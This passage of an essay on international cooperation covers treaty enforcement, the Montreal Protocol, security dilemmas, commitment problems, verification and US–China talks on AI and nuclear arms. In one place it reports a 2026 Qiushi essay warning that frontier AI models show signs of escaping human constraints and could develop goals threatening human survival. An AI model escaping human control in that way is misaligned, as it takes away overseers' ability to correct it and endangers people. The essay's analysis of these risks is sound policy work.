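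Nobody knows how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, or how capable an AI system must be before its makers lose control of it. Fear of crossing these thresholds may therefore be too weak to keep countries in an agreement. Hurlstone and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the climate, and recommend that countries create penalties of their own.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

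The parties to the Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. In the four-state example, suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.6. A state outside a coalition of three then gets 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 it would get by joining. But if only one or two states have joined, the restrictions cost an outsider less than the 1.5 it saves by staying out, so trade measures work only once enough countries belong. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, likewise find that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. A treaty can address this problem by taking effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified it.

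Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat to impose them less believable. Under the Montreal Protocol, however, the restrictions also stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so members had their own reason to carry out the threat.

Poorer countries had less to gain from replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a fund to pay these countries' extra costs of switching. China and India had stayed out until then, but China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. *Lessons for COP30*, an article by Earth.Org, credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

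The protocol was easier to make work than an agreement on weapons or AI would be. Barrett calculates that the benefits of a ban exceeded its costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The chemicals were also a small part of world trade, and their makers could sell substitutes. A threat to stop trading with the United States or China would have to cover far more goods to outweigh what either sees as a vital military advantage, and carrying it out would badly hurt the countries that made it.

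### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their goals. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

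Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice linked to better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other body can impose a penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They also found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller forums achieved more, perhaps because negotiators weaken the terms when they have to satisfy more countries.

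The finding on enforcement is based on very few cases. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the evidence comes from only two treaties, and no security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism. The members of treaties with enforcement may also have been more committed from the start, since governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply.

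The review included only treaties between more than two countries, which leaves out every bilateral agreement between Washington and Moscow, so it matters less for nuclear arms control than its headline suggests. Its result on transparency is weak evidence against inspections between two rivals, because each can respond directly if it catches the other cheating. It is better evidence that a large treaty is unlikely to achieve much if its members only have to report on themselves.

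### Two powers, a small club or everyone

A practical way to decide how many states an agreement needs is to list those that could each cause the catastrophe even if all the others kept their promises. The agreement should include each of those states, unless there is some other way to stop it, and as few others as possible.

A two-power deal suits a danger that only two states can cause. It is the easiest kind to sustain because each side's restraint clearly depends on the other's. It fails when a third state catches up, and China's growing arsenal may undermine limits agreed between the United States and Russia in this way. The two powers may also lose interest before then if they fear that outsiders will use the pause to overtake them.

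If several states could each cause the disaster, a small club has a better chance than a treaty open to all. Its weakness is that each of the last few states would rather leave the effort to the others. How much a missing member matters depends on the danger. In the first four-state example, three members achieve 4.5 of the possible 6, but when all four contributions are needed to avert the catastrophe, three members contribute and suffer it anyway. A club can offer payments or access to technology to bring in the states it needs. The Montreal Protocol used both rewards and punishment. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, a modelling study, finds that rewards work best while few players cooperate, and that it is best to switch to punishment once enough of them do.

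Only a universal treaty, or something close to it, can cover a danger that might start almost anywhere. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes this case for the trade in synthetic DNA, where a supplier in any unregulated country could serve customers whom others turn away. According to the same article, states will probably have difficulty agreeing on new obligations in the present political climate. Universal treaties often fail because they require little of their members or because an important state stays out, as the United States did with the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. Requiring every important state to join before a treaty takes effect can be worse. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and the holdouts now include the United States, China, India and, since it withdrew its ratification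 in 2023, Russia.

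## Finding what stops rivals who would all gain

Rivals often fail to make an agreement that would benefit all of them, and the remedy depends on the cause. Better inspections can help when governments expect each other to cheat, but they do little when governments are arguing over who should give up more. A fairer split could settle that argument but would do little to ease fears of cheating.

Rivals sometimes fail to agree because no available deal would leave both better off. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, ridicules the assumption that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments also use arms talks to seek an advantage, so joining talks does not prove that a country wants a deal. A useful first question is therefore whether there are any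 terms both sides would accept if each could be sure the other would comply.

### Arms that look the same in attack and defence

The security dilemma arises because much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a powerful navy to protect its shipping. But *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that any navy strong enough to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as preparation for an invasion. A rivalry like this can grow even if neither side wants a war.

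Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors | A milder dilemma, in which rivals may be able to be safe at the same time |
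| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed | Safest |

When offensive and defensive weapons look different, a peaceful state can buy only defensive ones, such as fortifications. Its neighbours can then see that it is not preparing an attack, and they will have some warning if its intentions change. When the weapons look alike, a peaceful state buys the same arms as an aggressor, so its purchases don't reassure its neighbours. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous combination, in which the weapons look alike and attackers have the advantage. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are similarly ambiguous because they can be used for defence or attack.

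The security dilemma is the likely cause if both governments are content with things as they are and each would disarm if it were sure the other would too. Jervis suggests inspections, small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats, and bans on weapons useful mainly for attack. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms made it harder for either to attack the other across the ocean. Such remedies are dangerous against a real aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s believed that Hitler had limited grievances, and their efforts to reassure him helped bring about the war.

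### Fear of the rival's larger share

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that cooperation can fail even when nobody cheats, because states care how much they gain compared with their partners. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a state would gain 3 and its partner 5. If k is 1, the state's satisfaction is 1 and it accepts. If k is 2, its satisfaction is −1 and it refuses, even though the deal would have made it better off.

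Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each published a reply in 1991. Snidal showed that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows. If two of four states make the deal above, the one that gains 3 falls behind its partner by 2 but moves ahead of each of the other two by 3. Powell argued that relative gains matter when a partner could benefit from turning its larger gain into military force. If war would be damaging enough to rule this out, a state can safely accept the smaller share.

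These arguments suggest that relative gains should be a serious obstacle to coordination on AI, where only the United States and China compete at the frontier and either might hope for a decisive military advantage. Relative gains should matter less for limits on nuclear weapons, as long as each side could still retaliate after any attack.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats relative gains as a commitment problem, because a state could accept the smaller share if its partner could credibly promise never to exploit its new strength. Showing that this problem is present requires evidence that leaders fear a specific disadvantage will later expose them to military danger or economic extortion, and hard bargaining for a larger share is not enough. Fearon finds little evidence of such fear in Grieco's own case, the talks between the United States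 and the European Community on trade barriers.

Where the fear is real, negotiators can even out the gains or compensate the side that gets less. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends choosing measures that reduce states' economic and military power as little as possible.

### Promises that a rising state cannot bind itself to keep

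A commitment problem can even lead to war between rational states that both know a bargain would leave them better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) uses this problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before it becomes too strong. In an invented example, two such states dispute something worth 100 in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war in the first period but only 30% in the second.

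- Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to the declining state and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the rising state.
- Splitting the prize 80 to 20 in both periods would give them 160 and 40, so both would prefer this to war.
- By the second period, the rising state could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 20.
- Even if the declining state took the whole 100 in the first period, it could then keep at most 40 in the second. Its total of 140 would be less than the 150 it expects from war, so it attacks at once.

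The rising state may be sincere when it offers the 80 to 20 split, but its future leaders will be able to demand more, and nobody can stop them. In Fearon's account, this inability to make a binding promise causes the war, and growth in the rival's power alone would not. Powell (2006) shows that the same basic mechanism underlies the other commitment problems Fearon describes, including the temptation to strike first in a crisis. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

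A commitment problem is likely if a state rejects terms that would suit it today because of what the other side could do later. The two sides can reduce the problem by making the shift in power slower or smaller, or by exchanging concessions in steps so that neither gives up its means of retaliation before the other does.

Power transition theory applies a related idea to whole eras. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed it in 1958 and thought a rising power was most dangerous if it was also dissatisfied. Graham Allison made the idea famous in 2017 by counting 16 rivalries between a rising and a ruling power over 500 years. Twelve ended in war, and he warned that the United States and China could go to war too. If this is right, long-term agreements between them will be hard to make. The United States would expect China to abandon any limits once it was stronger, and China would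 suspect that the limits were meant to keep it in second place.

Critics doubt the history. Allison's total depends heavily on which rivalries he includes. In 2009 Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino found that power transitions are rare and more often result from great wars than cause them. It is also unclear whether China is still catching up. Adjusted for price differences between the countries, its economy is already larger than America's. At market exchange rates, it fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024.

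Nuclear weapons also weaken the comparison with earlier centuries. In the example above, a peaceful bargain becomes possible once war costs each side at least 15 instead of 10. A nuclear war would cost far more than the prize. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect war, but good reason to write agreements that could survive a change in the balance of power.

### Holding out for better terms

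States usually have several agreements to choose from, and each state prefers the one that favours it. In Fearon's 1998 model, agreements are easier to enforce when states care more about the future, because a state that cheats has more to lose. This is why many theorists had assumed that caring about the future makes cooperation easier. But it also makes better terms more valuable, so states may hold out longer before they agree.

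Suppose two rival states can split a benefit worth 1 a year either 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Each loses 0.1 a year until they agree. A state that cheats gets 1.5 a year until the other notices, after which cooperation ends for good. If neither side gives way immediately, Fearon's formulas give the following results.

| Yearly discount on future benefits | Average wait for an agreement | Longest delay in noticing cheating that the agreement can survive |
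|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 3.7 years |
| 5% | 4 years | 7.5 years |
| 2% | 10 years | 18.7 years |

The most patient pair can tolerate much weaker monitoring than the least patient pair, but takes five times as long to agree. The wait is shorter when both sides lose more by not having an agreement. At a discount rate of 2%, raising each side's loss from 0.1 to 0.6 a year cuts the average wait from ten years to five.

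Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War better than a simple prisoner's dilemma does. In June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this gave it. Dulles knew the arms race was expensive, but he expected the Soviet Union to give way first. McGuire reasons similarly when he advises extending the American lead in AI before seeking limits from China.

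Bargaining over shares is the likely obstacle when both sides prefer the terms on offer to no agreement, but each waits for the other to make the last concession. A believable deadline can help. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. But deadlines lose their force if governments expect to extend them, and the later Uruguay Round ran past three. An agreement that lasts for less time may also be easier to reach, because each side loses less by accepting the worse terms.

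As Fearon acknowledges, governments that think an agreement would be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so many enforcement failures leave no record of talks. This makes it easy to overestimate how often bargaining is the main problem. Drezner (2000) found that enforcement problems, not bargaining problems, undermine multilateral economic sanctions.

### Inspections that reveal too much

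Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often cannot let inspectors look wherever they like, because inspections that could detect cheating also reveal other military secrets. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by using what it learned in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. No deal is possible if the least access that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely allow.

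By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspecting his palaces would have revealed how to reach him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide, which contributed to the war in 2003.

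Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could easily track battleship construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Checking land and air forces would have required inspectors, since civilian factories could quickly switch to military aircraft. Britain resisted inspection, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

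Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", based on the scale of military spending rather than a count of agreements. Military spending was $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of world output, and they say that states arm largely free of agreed limits. The arms races they study, in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. This is good evidence that the trade-off between openness and security arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history. The trade-off did not necessarily cause 40% of the world's arming, since other obstacles might have prevented agreement anyway.

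When fear of exposing other secrets blocks an agreement, the typical sign is that a state accepts limits but refuses inspections, especially at sites that hold those secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether the state is complying, though each side must trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep out spies. Better satellites also help, because a state can use them without entering its rival's territory.

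Dual-use technology can make the trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 29 cases covering 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period. It looks at how easily observers can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. It also looks at how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors might learn.

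| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little about a country's tanks or ships, which helps explain why many states accept nuclear inspections. For technologies in the dead zone, inspectors also need close access, but they may learn a great deal beyond what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe placed five technologies there, and the only agreement they found was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major problems with verification.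 This pattern fits the theory well, though five is a small number.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest that governments limit how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them. But under this approach, other states can respond only after someone has broken the rules. A late response may be tolerable after a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be useless after a catastrophe that nobody survived. Their forecast about military AI is also less convincing for limits on training the largest models, because that training needs data centres that are hard to hide.

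### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. It drew on a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which held that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating if governments still ran the dangerous facilities. An international authority would therefore own or manage these facilities worldwide, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Baruch added a demand that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators.

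Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would start with disarmament.

| | American plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control, introduced in stages | A ban on making, storing and using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once the controls work | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
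| Control | An international authority owns or manages dangerous facilities and inspects others | Each government punishes violations under its own laws, and talks on controls continue |
| Punishing states | No veto | The Security Council veto remains |

On 30 December the commission endorsed the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet consent. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared facilities, and in 1948 it accepted that the ban and the controls could begin together. It still rejected international ownership, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

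There may never have been a deal that both the US and Soviet governments would have accepted. In August 1945 Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and a year later the US Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. If Stalin was determined to have the bomb whatever he was offered, there was no shared gain that an obstacle could have blocked.

If a deal was possible, the commitment problem best explains why the two governments missed it in 1946. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory while the United States still had bombs, then rely on an American promise to give them up. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs first and trust a closed country not to build any in secret. Under either plan, one side would have given up its main protection in exchange for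 a promise. The argument over the veto was also about commitment, because it concerned who could punish a state that broke its promise.

The other causes explain less. Each country's atomic programme alarmed the other, as in a security dilemma, but the usual remedy is inspection, and the two governments could not agree on that either. Relative gains mattered because the United States would still have known how to make a bomb and could have rearmed first if the agreement collapsed. The Soviet fear of this is itself a commitment problem in Fearon's sense. Bargaining over shares may have added to the delay, since the Soviet Union could expect better terms once it had a bomb.

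The closest competing explanation is the conflict between openness and security. Foreign inspectors and managers could have revealed the locations of Soviet factories to the only country able to attack them with atomic bombs. Nikita Khrushchev later told an American diplomat that inspectors could no more resist spying than a mouse could resist cheese. American officials worried too, and a 1951 CIA report recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets. Changing the order of steps would probably not have saved the plan, because the two sides still disagreed about ownership and inspection even after the Soviet concession in 1948.

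## What the United States and China would accept

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not accept each other's terms for controlling nuclear weapons. The United States and China now face a similar question of whether they can accept each other's terms on AI and nuclear weapons. Both governments have publicly endorsed safeguards on AI, but they disagree about who should write the rules, and neither has offered to slow its own AI development.

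### American aims

The Trump administration's first aim in AI is to stay ahead. It titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" in May 2026. He also said the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that he also wanted a protocol to keep the strongest models away from terrorists and criminals, and hoped to spread American practices and values to the rest of the world. These aims would not limit what American companies may build.

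The US government fears an agreement that would hold back American companies while China caught up, or give an international body power over them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump opposed global AI regulation again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day he said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). These positions are compatible because an agreement between the two leaders gives no authority to anyone else.

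Trump's team showed little interest when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged it to continue the AI talks with China that Biden began. That changed after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of its Mythos model in April 2026. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a newspaper report from that May, Bessent met worried bank executives and advised the government to review future models before release. AI companies objected, and the White House weakened the plan by promising that reviews would be voluntary, but the same alarm still led officials to explore an emergency channel with Beijing.

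### The Senate and the next president

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are there, 34 can block it. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both parties.

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty banning all nuclear tests, in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, 19 short of the two-thirds needed to approve it. Opponents argued that small secret tests might escape detection and that the United States might one day have to test its ageing warheads. A treaty limiting frontier AI would require much more of the United States than the test ban, which only required it to continue a halt in testing that had begun in 1992.

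Presidents can get arms treaties through the US Senate by making concessions. The Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, after President Obama had promised large sums to modernise the nuclear weapons complex.

Presidents often avoid the Senate by making political commitments, which the next president can drop. Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties without a Senate vote. George W. Bush left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

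US policy toward the World Health Organization reversed with each of the last two changes of president. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2020, Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump ordered withdrawal again on his first day back in 2025. The United States left in January 2026. A Chinese official weighing an American promise on pathogens or AI therefore has to ask whether it would outlast the next election. This is also a commitment problem, but it comes from elections and would exist even if China were not rising.

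### Treasury, Commerce and the chips

The United States relies mainly on chip export controls to keep its lead in AI. Since October 2022 it has barred sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have got around the ban by smuggling chips and by renting computing power in other countries.

In 2026 the US administration allowed limited chip sales to China. The Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, a less advanced model made by the American company Nvidia. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University explains that Beijing feared tampering and did not want Washington to have authority over its supplies. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and in November Bessent reported few orders.

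The administration has also quarrelled over how strictly to enforce the ban. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, just after the November 2026 midterm elections, for failing to blacklist the company. The article's sources said Lutnick had feared escalating the trade war. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place, but it had not added any company to its main blacklist in more than a year.

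Trump has not clearly taken a side on chip exports. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* cites a *Washington Post* report that Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue tighter restrictions. But he told reporters on 16 November that he understood "both sides". Bessent later played down the disagreement.

Bessent is the hard-liner on chips and also the administration's leading voice for AI talks. Lutnick's reluctance to tighten controls suited Beijing, but there is no sign that it came from concern about AI safety. This dispute therefore does not divide supporters of diplomacy from opponents.

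Congress could also block a deal in which a president eased the controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend the controls to computing power rented remotely. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China.

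### Chinese aims and the fear of a trap

Xi wants "constructive strategic stability" with the United States, based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). On AI, Chinese officials also want human control, a larger role for developing countries and an end to American technology restrictions.

China's main fear is that limits would make its second place permanent, as power transition theory would predict of a rising state. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion looks reasonable from Beijing, because an equal cap on future development would preserve the American lead, and the United States is proposing safeguards while trying to deny China the chips it needs to catch up.

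Chinese scholars have described what kinds of AI cooperation they would accept. Their views are not official policy, but they help shape the debate in China. The newsletter aisafetychina collected several of these views in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and favoured technical exchanges on safety tests and joint exercises. She also wanted ways to communicate about AI incidents, because one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would share testing methods and incident reports if the exchange was mutual, but ruled out Chinese participation in reviews whose terms the United States had set alone.

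Beijing prefers to write general rules at the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council and can seek support from many developing countries. In 2026 it also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Cai warned against a closed club of technological powers, but the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework. China can hold both positions by talking to Washington about specific dangers while insisting that the UN write the general rules. Because the United States objects to UN control, those two-power talks are the only forum both sides readily accept.

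Outsiders know much less about who could block an agreement in China. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but it does not reject what the Communist Party's leaders have approved. Resistance would come earlier and in private, perhaps from armed forces worried about secrecy or economic agencies worried about growth. Xi could probably overrule them, so a promise he really wanted to make would face fewer obstacles than an American president's. Foreigners would also find it harder to check whether China was keeping the promise, because the country has no opposition party or free press to expose a breach.

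### A smaller arsenal and the case for hiding it

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal. A state with few weapons can deter a stronger rival only if some would survive an attack, and hiding them makes that more likely. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and its rival can destroy 95% of those it can find. Five survive if the rival can find them all, and about 52 survive if it can find only half. Inspections and detailed declarations would therefore weaken China's deterrent more than that of the United States, which could lose many weapons and still retaliate with thousands.

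This argument gets weaker as the arsenal grows. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 repeated the promise never to use nuclear weapons first and said China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but gave no numbers. Chinese experts often attribute the build-up to American missile defences and accurate conventional missiles, which could leave China too few weapons to retaliate. That may well be the reason, but China's secrecy makes it hard for Washington to tell a force meant for retaliation from one meant for coercion.

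China continues to demand that the United States and Russia make large cuts first. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that Beijing, which has about 620 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, sees itself as being on a different level. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to China's level. At today's numbers, the United States would have to cut its arsenal by 88%. No Senate is likely to approve this, so for now the demand amounts to a refusal to limit warhead numbers. It does not rule out talking about nuclear risks, since Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Xi joined Trump and President Vladimir Putin in a short statement in November.

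McGuire sees a deeper hostility to arms control in China. He cites Chinese military strategists who call it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He also thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of responsibility that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders. But China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when fear of a Soviet nuclear attack during a border conflict drove much of its leadership out of Beijing. China responded with shelters and dispersal rather than treaties, so a nuclear scare may lead a weaker state to prepare to survive an attack instead of negotiating.

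China has also made one major concession. It signed the test-ban treaty in 1996 after about 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. A government obsessed with traps should have refused, because the treaty would have made that disadvantage permanent. However, China has not ratified it, and American officials have since accused China of testing secretly.

### What the *Qiushi* essay reveals about policy

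The strongest Chinese warning about AI appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. Qing Yuan concluded that no country could manage such cross-border risks alone.

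The warning about survival is close to the central argument for great-power coordination, but it takes up only one sentence of a long essay. Much of the rest is about the gap between rich and poor countries and the harm done by "unilateral" export controls. To rebuild trust, Qing Yuan recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Projects on those subjects would do little to stop anyone from losing control of an AI system.

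jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may take the essay as the journal's view. Its publication there makes the subject safer for officials to raise, but it doesn't commit any ministry to anything. The essay also doesn't call for slowing down. The Chinese AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would be a step towards the process Qing Yuan fears.

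An announcement by China's economic planning agency on 3 November is closer to policy. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head there, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险* (Zhou 周, 2026) reports that the agency also wants companies to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and security flaws. The plan also includes supervised trials that give companies more room to experiment and make mistakes. At the press conference, Wang called AI safety a problem that no single company, industry or country could solve, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

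Wang gave no date for the law. China still has no national AI law (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. A law that could delay a powerful Chinese model would be much better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the essay or the announcement.

### How one dispute stops talks on another

Linkage means that progress on one issue depends on another. A state may use it to bargain, for example by offering trade in return for arms limits, or to punish a rival by breaking off talks the rival values. Linkage can also arise when another country has just outraged a leader's public and the leader cannot risk being seen cooperating with it.

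China used linkage as a punishment in July 2024. Its foreign ministry announced that it had put off a second round of nuclear arms control talks with the United States because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The first round, held in Washington in November 2023, had been the two countries' first such talks in almost five years. The Biden administration had pressed for the talks much harder than China had, so Beijing lost little by stopping them, and doing so also protected the secrecy of its arsenal. Taiwan may have been as much a convenient reason as a real one.

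| Dispute | What happened to other business |
|---|---|
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | President Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on a signed nuclear arms treaty, and the United States never ratified it |
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, August 2022 | China cancelled or suspended eight forms of cooperation, including military and climate talks |
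| American arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | China stopped the nuclear talks in July, but in November it agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
| American chip rule, 16 November 2026 | China threatened "necessary measures", but the summit took place three days later |

The last two cases show that leaders can protect an agreement from a dispute when they want the agreement enough. The 2026 rule was a severe test. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the administration issued it on the day Trump left for Asia. It requires licences to send advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and it requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. Beijing called the rule economic coercion, but Xi still met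 Trump. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action using AI.

China may have kept chips separate from the talks partly because it now needs American chips less. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) gave this as one reason chips were largely absent from the leaders' meeting in May. Chinese-made chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

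Taiwan is harder to set aside. At the Shenzhen meeting Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on the island and avoid major disruptions to relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026). Trump replied, according to the same report, that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. This long-standing American wording falls short of the open opposition that Xi had asked for in September. Trump has also tied Taiwan to other issues. In May he called a pending $14 billion arms package for the island a "very good negotiating chip", though in June Secretary of State Marco Rubio insisted that the sales were not up for negotiation. American law commits the United States to providing Taiwan with defensive arms, so no president can easily promise to end the sales.

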